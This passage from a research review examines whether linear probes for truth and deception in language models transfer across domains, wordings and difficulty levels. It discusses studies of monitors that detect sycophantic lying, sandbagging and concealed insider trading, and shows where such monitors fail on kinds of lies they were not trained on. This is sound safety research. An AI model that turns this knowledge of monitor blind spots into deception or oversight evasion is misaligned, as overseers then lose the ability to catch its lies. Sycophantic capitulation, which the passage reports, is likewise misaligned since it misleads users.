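A probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven separate probes. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about equally well, so the multi-task probe may have been a sum of task-specific detectors.

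Setting a threshold for a new task was also difficult. Azizian and colleagues wanted no more than 30% of wrong answers to pass as correct. With the default threshold, 34% passed on average, and in the worst fifth of cases at least 69% did. A cautious method that calibrated the threshold on several other tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that passed from 52% to 24%.

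### Hallucination neurons

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested detectors built on individual neurons. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons could predict when it would hallucinate, meaning state something false with apparent confidence. Vaddi and Vaddi scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of the vector it adds to the model's main activation, then trained sparse classifiers on these scores to predict whether an answer was wrong.

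They used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a transfer gap of 0.220. The table gives averages over the five models, with the training domain on the left:

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
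| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers for code hardly worked even on code, so they could not be expected to work well in other domains. The gap remains when code is excluded, with averages of 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them.

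A bigger problem is that the domains also differ in task, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of task. The general questions are trivia. In finance, the model labels the sentiment of sentences from financial news, in code it decides whether a program has a security flaw, and in the moral task it judges behaviour. Labelling a neutral sentence as positive isn't much like inventing a date.

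Probes transferred best between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. In Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects depend on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice, while the others are not. Researchers would have to test law and science in different formats, or trivia in a multiple-choice format, to decide between these explanations.

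Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In one model, the classifier for code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But if a model condemns behaviour too readily, its condemnations may be wrong more often than its approvals. A classifier that responds to whether the model condemns or approves could then rank right and wrong answers in reverse without detecting errors. Some tests were also very small, with 26 to 264 examples each.

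Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a sparse classifier on the same domain with different random seeds. On average, only 47% of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. Different sets of neurons can therefore support the same prediction within one domain. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by less than one percentage point, so they seem to mark errors more than cause them.

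### Choosing between supplied answers

A third design lies between reading statements and generating answers. The model reads a question together with a candidate answer, and the probe scores the candidate. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, did this with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated

d = h(question, right answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer),

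where h is the activation at the end of the answer, scaled to length 1. Averaging d over 50 questions gave them a correctness direction. Subtracting the wrong answers matters because it removes whatever changes when the model reads any answer at all.

They compared directions from three multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU-Biology (high-school biology) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, all cosines were between −0.16 and 0.16. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, none exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. The highest cosine, 0.311, was between science and biology in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. These directions are much closer to orthogonal than those of Azizian and colleagues.

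Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models keep separate directions for different kinds of correctness, but their transfer results complicate this. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the direction from ARC-Challenge to choose answers in other datasets, compared with choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
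|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge itself | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction worked nearly as well on biology as on science in all three models, although the science and biology directions were almost orthogonal in Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, the science direction beat the biology direction, which brought no improvement. MMLU provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for finding a direction, so the biology direction was probably inaccurate, and two poor estimates of the same direction can have a low cosine. The science direction also helped more with world history than with chemistry, so its performance didn't depend on how close the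 subject was to science.

The science direction did badly when the kind of judgement changed. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, it did worse than the model's own probabilities. On TruthfulQA, it improved results only a fraction as much as the direction derived from TruthfulQA itself.

In a last test, Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the science direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the change in format, from short phrases in the science data to whole sentences here. But the answers also came from a different source, the model itself rather than a dataset. They suggest finding a new direction from whole-sentence answers, but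 didn't test whether this would help.

### Training on 41 datasets

An earlier study of supplied answers is more encouraging about training on varied data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, as was common at the time. The probe was right 82% of the time on TruthfulQA but 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

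The probes were then trained on 41 datasets and tested on the same eight, which covered three types of task that the training data left out: summarisation, short-answer questions and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the simpler method of subtracting average activations. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65%. The variety of tasks mattered far more than the amount of data, as ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

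The models that Liu and colleagues probed didn't write the answers, although the researchers describe their probes as separating a model's correct and incorrect outputs. The wrong answers came from multiple-choice options, altered text or OpenAI's GPT models, so a probe might learn to recognise text written by GPT. That can't fully explain the results, because the probes reached 71% to 73% on two sentence-completion datasets that supplied their own wrong answers.

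The drop in a probe's performance on new tasks depended on how Liu and colleagues trained it. When they added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression improved by ten percentage points, from 69% to 79%, while the averaging method improved by only one point, from about 70% to 72%. Logistic regression seems to have made better use of cues specific to each dataset. A large transfer gap can therefore arise because a probe does unusually well on the datasets it was trained on.

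Liu and colleagues found that training probes on more tasks improved their performance on new tasks, whereas Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks still left a large gap. The results are compatible, since the 70% accuracy Liu and colleagues reported also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Liu and colleagues used many more datasets, but they tested probes on answers supplied to the model, so their results don't show that 41 datasets would be enough for answers a model writes itself.

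### Changes of wording

A truth probe can fail on negated statements even when the subject stays the same. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in a small Qwen model. It scored an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements.

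In that case the signal was present but the training data was too narrow. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether unusual wording could weaken the signal itself. They rewrote true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation or odd word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text, so that narrow training data couldn't explain a failure.

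They measured how unfamiliar the text was to a model by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token).

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it equals 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. The probes' AUROC fell on all four datasets as perplexity rose. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and declined as the alterations became heavier. The decline was about as steep on questions the model could answer correctly in their original form, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain it.

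Translation lowered AUROC considerably but barely increased perplexity, so perplexity wasn't the only influence. Negation had almost no effect on the retrained non-linear probes. The failure of ordinary truth probes on negated statements is therefore a problem with their training, whereas heavy typos seem to make a statement's truth harder to read from the activations.

These changes also affected some subjects more than others. Statements about sociology and marketing remained fairly easy to classify, while those about world history became much harder. Haller and colleagues found that the difference didn't depend on how familiar the original statements were to the model, though subjects with longer sentences were sometimes affected more. The wording of a legal document could therefore make a truth probe fail, even if the model represents legal truth the same way as any other truth.

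### Perfect transfer with a shared template

A shared format can make transfer look better than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from lies in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Each probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects.

Every lie followed an instruction to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probes could have scored 1.0 by recognising the game, as Nyoma acknowledges. A probe that recognises the game would transfer to any subject tested with the same prompts. When Nyoma moved the probes from geography to science, the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer of the model. The high scores at the earliest layers are also consistent with a signal that comes partly from the prompt, because those layers have done little processing of the facts.

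Nyoma then changed the template by training probes on the fiction game and testing them on a bluffing game, or the reverse. Mean AUROC was 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families. These tests represented activations differently, so the drop from 1.0 doesn't exactly measure the template's effect.

Both games still include an instruction to deceive someone, and a probe might detect that instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem in probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. When a model played a game in which it could lie, such probes didn't consistently rank its lies above its honest replies.

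### Which failures follow the subject?

The designs differ in ways that limit how far their results can be compared:

| Study | What the probe classifies | What changes besides the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | the model's own answers | length of the working, supporting passages, difficulty |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | the model's own answers | the task, from trivia to sentiment labels |
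| Armstrong and colleagues | supplied answers | little within MMLU; the kind of judgement on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA |
| Liu and colleagues | supplied answers | the task and the source of wrong answers |
| Haller and colleagues | supplied statements | wording, with the subject held fixed |
| Nyoma | honest answers and instructed lies | nothing in the main test, as the template is shared |

Probes on supplied text usually keep working when the subject changes and the format stays about the same. The science direction, for example, worked on world history. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good transfer between statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Those scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each pair of datasets. Poulis and colleagues likewise found consistently good transfer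 between simple factual tasks, but not to harder ones.

There are some signs that subject matters. The science direction helped little with chemistry. Vicidomini found that a direction obtained with a simple method scored 0.792 on one collection of facts but 0.638 on a mixture of that collection and TruthfulQA. A logistic regression probe trained on the mixture reached 0.841, so much of the loss came from the simple method. TruthfulQA also differs from the other facts in ways besides subject.

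The evidence is much less clear for answers that models write themselves. The failure of probes to transfer between trivia and biology in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues comes closest to a pure effect of subject, but biology questions may also be more specialised and need different kinds of answers. The failures in mathematics could come from the extra steps. The task's format may explain as much as the domain in the neuron study. A cleaner test would ask equally difficult questions in law, biology and history in the same format, then repeat them in a second format.

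### Why small models limit the conclusion

Haller and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the other studies in the table used models with at most 13 billion parameters. Small models know less, and missing knowledge can look like a failure of transfer. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Vicidomini tested completed only 32% of 200 factual prompts correctly. A larger model that knows the law could have a truth signal for legal claims that a small one lacks, and a probe trained on geography might detect it.

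The available comparisons don't establish how transfer changes with model size. In the neuron study, the gap was smallest (0.160) in the 8-billion-parameter model and largest (0.294) in a 3.8-billion-parameter model, which wasn't the smallest model tested. The correctness directions for science and TruthfulQA were more similar in the large Qwen model than in the small one, but less similar in the larger Llama than in the smaller one. Liu and colleagues got better results from the 13-billion-parameter Llama than from the 7-billion one, but their best results came from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model in the tests of wording.

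Ying and colleagues found good transfer with five types of truth in another 70-billion-parameter Llama, but their 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, so size alone doesn't explain why some probes transfer and others fail. Leading models are more knowledgeable than any of these and often reason at length before answering, so these results are not a reliable guide to how a probe would do on them.

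## What a failed transfer shows about the representation

A language model can have a shared direction for truth even when a truth probe fails in a new domain and its direction is nearly at right angles to that of a probe trained there. A simple model with a shared direction, like the one for confidence signals in the brain, shows how this can happen.

### A worked example

Suppose that the activation for a statement in domain k is

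h = y(a g + b sₖ) + noise,

where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The direction g is the same in every domain, while sₖ is bound to domain k, and a and b set their strengths. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let a = 1 and b = 3, so that the domain-bound part is three times as strong as the shared part.

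In domain 1, a difference-of-means probe (the kind found by simple averaging) learns the direction a g + b s₁. Its sensitivity d′ is the gap between its average scores for true and false statements, in standard deviations of the noise:

- in domain 1, d′ = 2√(a² + b²) = 6.32
- in any other domain, d′ = 2a² / √(a² + b²) = 0.63

If the noise is normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The probe therefore has an AUROC of 1.00 in its training domain and 0.67 in other domains, where s₁, the direction with most of the probe's weight, contributes only noise. A probe along g would have a d′ of 2a = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 in every domain.

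Training on several domains at once brings the probe closer to g. When the data come equally from n domains, the shared part keeps its full strength in the average and each domain-bound part shrinks to 1/n of its strength. In a held-out domain,

d′ = 2a² / √(a² + b²/n).

With nine training domains, this gives 1.41, or an AUROC of 0.84. With 41 domains, the number of datasets Liu and colleagues trained on, the AUROC would be 0.90.

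Setting a = 0 removes the shared direction. A probe trained on nine domains then learns the sum of nine domain-specific directions. It still scores 0.92 on each of the nine, but only 0.50 on a held-out domain.

| Probe | Training domains, a = 1 | New domain, a = 1 | Training domains, a = 0 | New domain, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one domain | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Trained on nine domains | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
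| Along g | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe can therefore transfer poorly from one domain to another even when the domains share a good direction. Probes trained on two such domains can also be nearly perpendicular. When a = 1, their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, or an angle of about 84°. The same case is consistent with the drop that Azizian and colleagues found on a task left out of training, since a probe trained on six domains would score 0.81 on a seventh, compared with 1.00 for a probe trained on the seventh itself.

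Likewise, a probe's success on the domains it was jointly trained on doesn't show that the representation is general. With a = 1, the sum of the nine domain-bound directions scores 0.92 on each training domain, the same as g, so scores on those domains can't show which of the two a probe has found. With only two training domains, a sum of two unrelated directions would score above 0.99 on both.

The numbers show which experiments can distinguish the two cases. They are not predictions, because real activations have more noise in some directions than in others and don't have a single clean shared component.

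### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues try to explain why some researchers find a general truth direction and others find separate ones. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in a few and some that work in only one. In the worked example, a and b would then both be above zero, and there would be further directions that several domains share.

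To test the idea, they built a dataset with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water)
- logical (what follows from a set of premises)
- fictional (who carried the ring in Tolkien's novels)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

A language model wrote the true statements for the first four and then made false versions of them by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset.

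They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to establish its own answers. They then repeated each question with a note from a supposed expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured one option. A response counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, which happened 8.5% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the matching honest case, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

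In the second set, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie. The remaining three tests are older and cover role-played deception, sandbagging and concealed insider trading.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of material it was trained on. Transfer was far less even:

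| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Four truth types, without ethics | Sycophantic lying | 0.62 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another and to some older deception tests, but they largely failed on both new kinds of lie. A probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

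Transfer between the five truth types supports a shared direction, because a probe trained on one type had never seen the others. If a were zero, those transfer scores would be near 0.50. Some of the success could still come from wording, since the same procedure produced the false statements for four of the types, and "not" is more common in false statements than in true ones. The variety of negations reduces this risk. A control that uses only word patterns, like the one *How High Is 0.6?* applied to Marks and Tegmark's data, would measure how much of the transfer wording can explain.

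The evidence for a direction that also covers the two kinds of lie is weaker. The joint probe was tested on new examples but not on new domains, so its direction could be a sum of one direction for the truth types and others for the lies, as in the case where a = 0.

If expectation-inverted lies had only a domain-bound direction, a probe trained on them would score about 0.50 on ordinary statements. The actual score of 0.28 is well below that, which suggests that the probe detects literal truth but with the labels reversed, because the lies in its training data are true statements. (Reversing the sign of g in one domain of the worked example would turn the transfer score of 0.67 into 0.33.) The failure is therefore evidence that the model still represents literal truth in a similar way when it plays a dishonest person.

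It also means the joint probe can't be using literal truth alone, because it has to rank true statements as honest under ordinary prompts and as lies under the reversed one. A direction for breaking the user's expectations could produce both rankings, but it wouldn't detect sycophantic lies, where the model agrees with the user in both the honest and dishonest cases. The model may have a general direction for dishonesty, but a combination of narrower directions would produce the same results. Only a test on a kind of lie left out of the probe's training data could distinguish the two.

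It is practical to test a probe on a dataset left out of its training. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, retrained each probe on 28 of 29 datasets and scored it on the remaining one. It also kept the decision threshold at 0.5 instead of adjusting it to the new data. A developer running a monitor might have to do the same. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most diverse data possible, but warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a kind of deception it hasn't seen.

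### A better way to compare directions

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine similarity of their directions, which treats every dimension of activation space alike. But activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In the experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, each activation had 8,192 numbers, yet most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give the same score to every actual statement.

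Ying and colleagues therefore used a version of cosine similarity that weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the target domain, which records how their coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target domain's examples.

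The weighted similarity between a probe from one domain and a probe trained on the target domain accounted for 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC in the target domain. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some where probes transferred almost perfectly. This weakens the argument that truth directions must be separate because they are nearly orthogonal.

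Ordinary cosines can also be unstable or misleadingly high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the ordinary cosine between two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending only on which part of the data the researchers used. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the calculation.

The figure of 98% sounds like a discovery about how models organise truth, but it is mostly a consequence of the mathematics. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the relationship for balanced classes whose scores follow normal curves. If s is the transferred probe's d′ and the target domain's own probe separates the classes very well, the weighted similarity is close to

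s / √(4 + s²).

AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. Both formulas produce S-shaped curves that flatten similarly as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) in the middle.

The worked example follows this line closely. Each row compares a probe with the one that training in the new domain would produce, using the exact similarity for a = 1 and b = 3.

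| Probe | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine | 0.5 + weighted cosine/√π | Actual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one other domain | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Trained on nine other domains | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Along g | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The relationship extends beyond truth. The follow-up study also tested it on classifying people's gender from text and on standard language tasks, and the weighted similarity accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every setting, though only 79% with difference-of-means probes.

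Calculating the weighted similarity requires labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can test the probe on them directly. A low similarity is also as ambiguous as a low AUROC. It means this probe scores examples differently from the target domain's probe, but another direction might work well in both domains.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by removing information from the activations and checking which probes still worked. In their first method, they train a probe, delete its direction from every activation, train another probe on what is left, and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.

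They first ran this cycle on all domains together and found five directions that worked in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They then removed the directions shared only by groups of domains and repeated the cycle within each domain. Most of the directions found within a single domain were accurate there and close to chance in the others.

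This is good evidence that domain-bound directions exist. The five general directions have the same weakness as the joint probe, because they were tested on the same domains that supplied the training data. They also may not be five separate signals. A logistic regression probe's direction usually differs from that of the line between the average true and false activations, so deleting it leaves some of the difference between the averages for a later probe to find.

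The second method, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for every value of a property, which is necessary and sufficient to stop any linear classifier from extracting that property. *LEACE* (2023) explains that this condition determines what has to be removed but leaves some freedom over where the activations end up. The method uses that freedom to change the activations as little as possible, which usually doesn't mean using a perpendicular projection.

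*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for the sample used to calculate the change but may not hold for new data. Non-linear classifiers may still recover the property.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked on the type they were trained on. Transfer between the remaining types worsened unevenly, so a probe might still work on some of them and fail completely on others.

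If every domain shared one direction and had no other overlap, erasing one domain would affect transfer among all the rest equally. The uneven damage therefore supports the claim that some directions are shared only within certain groups of domains. Ying and colleagues then estimated how much of the truth signal each possible group of domains shares, and found the largest amounts in groups of three to six.

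That estimate depends on the strong assumption that erasing one domain's truth signal removes every direction it shares with any other domain. But for a property with two values, LEACE removes only one direction. In the worked example, this removes a fraction a²/(a² + b²) of g, which is 10% when the domain-bound part is three times as strong as the shared part, and 90% when the shared part is three times as strong. In the 10% case, a probe along what remains of g would still score 0.91 in the other domains. The estimate also includes a penalty on the total number of directions, which favours one direction shared by six domains over six separate ones. There is better evidence that partly shared directions exist than there is for the estimate of how much they carry.

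### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a chat assistant. The drop in transfer to sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues found in the 70-billion-parameter Llama also appeared in a smaller one, again with probes trained on the four truth types other than ethics:

| Llama model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
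| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do.

Transfer scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the domain-bound strength rose or the shared strength fell. In the worked example, transfer would fall from 0.74 to 0.62 if the domain-bound strength b rose from about 2.0 to 4.5 and the shared direction didn't change. A probe along g would still score 0.92. The same fall would occur if b stayed at 3 and the shared strength a dropped from about 1.2 to 0.8, but then even the best shared probe would get worse. Better training data for the probe could fix the first problem but only partly fix the second.

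The probe training method also matters. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Transfer in the base models was never good, with AUROC always below 0.75.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that the shared signal survives post-training. Part of the evidence comes from two rankings of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads first by how much their output changed when a user's claim was wrong instead of right, and then by how much it changed when a statement was false instead of true. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%.

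Pandey compared versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which differ in their post-training. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap fell only from 79% to 71%. In a controlled experiment, Pandey trained two smaller models to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. Sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and false statements changed by less than 0.03.

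However, two behaviors can share a head without sharing a direction. Many of the same heads were active when models agreed with opinions that have no right answer, but the opinion direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction for factual errors. Probe transfer is more relevant to monitoring. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

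These scores are higher than those of Ying and colleagues, but the probes' task was easier. Pandey's labels record whether the user's claim is wrong, and the probe reads the activation before the model answers, so the training and test sets both involve a false claim in the text. Ying and colleagues label whether the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could detect the user's mistake through a shared direction and still represent abandoning its own answer quite differently.

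Pandey attributes the earlier failures to full probes picking up task-specific details, and says that differences of means capture only the shared part. The worked example supports the first point but contradicts the second, because its difference-of-means probe puts three times as much weight on the domain-bound direction as on the shared one. According to the detailed description of Pandey's transfer test, its probes were also logistic regressions rather than differences of means. The better transfer more likely came from using identical templates and different facts for the two tasks.

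Together, the two studies make it plausible that post-training leaves a signal for false claims largely intact while changing how a model represents its own sycophantic answers. Checking this would require training probes for both properties on the same base and chat models, and including a test on a kind of lie left out of the probes' training data.

### Does a monitor's direction have to affect behaviour?

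Marks and Tegmark tested their directions by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs and checking whether its output changes.

Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding the domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average. Adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but raised the log probability of the wrong one more. Both effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% and lowering them by about 7%.

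The comparison also favoured the domain-specific directions, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them came from factual material similar to the test questions, while the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one.

Other experiments show that a direction can be good for detection but poor for steering, even within one domain. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions ranged from the plain difference of means to versions increasingly adjusted for how activations vary within each class. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

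The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the best truthfulness probe steered the models only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means did. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so how far the best probe falls short in steering depends on the property.

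A probe classifies better if its direction tilts away from an irrelevant property that overlaps with truth. But adding the tilted direction to an activation also changes that property, and moves the activation less efficiently from false to true. This tilt also weakened Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression direction.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an extreme case. One direction separated real from invented subjects perfectly, but the direction that made models refuse to answer separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models.

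A general direction's weak steering effect is not a reason to reject it for detection, because a monitor only has to read a signal. Suppose that, in the worked example, the model's answers in each domain depended on sₖ and not on g. Steering along g would not change the answers, but a monitor along g would still score 0.92 in every domain.

Steering can still provide useful evidence, because a direction that reliably changes a model's answers when added is less likely to be a mere correlate of the labels in one dataset. There may also be less of a trade-off between detection and steering than these experiments suggest. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with large effects on later computation substantially improved steering and kept most of the probes' ability to detect a concept.

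But a direction's success at steering is weak evidence that it will transfer. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, domain-specific directions steered best but were close to useless for detection in other domains. A developer who chose a monitor's direction by its effect on factual answers could therefore pick one that fails in a new field.

Ying and colleagues suggest that steering is weak because the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific directions, which are the ones that actually affect the model's behavior. They infer that such a direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. But if it is only a combination, it corresponds to the case with a = 0, and the monitor would work in the domains that supplied its training data and score 0.50 in the next one.

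## Probes trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones

Most experiments that compare domains let difficulty change too. Poulis and colleagues varied the two separately. They made items harder within each of two domains, city locations and arithmetic, and also tested probes trained on one domain on the other. This let them compare the effects of changing domain and changing difficulty in the same model.

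### Cities and sums

They measured difficulty by the number of steps needed to check a statement, and built nine tasks:

| Task | What the model has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | a count over two cities | exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
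| F4 | a count over five cities | exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

All six city tasks rely on the same knowledge of where cities are, so missing facts are unlikely to explain a failure on the harder ones. The false equations were off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate would often not be enough to reject them.

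Poulis and colleagues used two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the transfer scores are from layer 25 of 32.

Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect on F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers onwards. For arithmetic, F4 and F5, the signal appeared in later layers. Results on F3 resembled those on the simple tasks, probably because the model can check two cities one at a time without counting. To find where performance drops, Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities. A probe's AUROC on its own task fell from almost 1.0 to about 0.8 at three cities, then hardly changed.

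The main comparisons between tasks were:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple city statements (F0 to F2) | 0.96, or 1.0 with an instruction |
| Two-step arithmetic | Simple city statements, with an instruction | 0.96 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |
| Two-city counting | Five-city counting | 0.57 |
| Five-city counting | Five-city counting | 0.82 |
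| Three-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic, with one particular instruction | 0.59 |

A probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 did almost as well at telling true statements about cities from false ones, but much worse on equations with one more operation. Instructions asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct improved transfer. Adding a nonsense sentence of the same length, or a plain request to read the statement, didn't improve it in the same way.

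The probe for two-step arithmetic worked on easier material from another subject but not on harder material from its own subject. So in these tests, the difficulty of the test items mattered more than the difficulty of the training items. Fine distinctions also limited transfer in the human experiments.

### Which explanation fits which failure

The score of 0.59 for three-step arithmetic came from a single prompt, "Is the following correct?", so it is only weak evidence that the model hardly computes whether such equations are true. With the other instructions, probes trained on three-step arithmetic transferred well to simple city statements. This would be very unlikely unless the activations for those equations contained some information about truth, along a direction that also works for simple facts.

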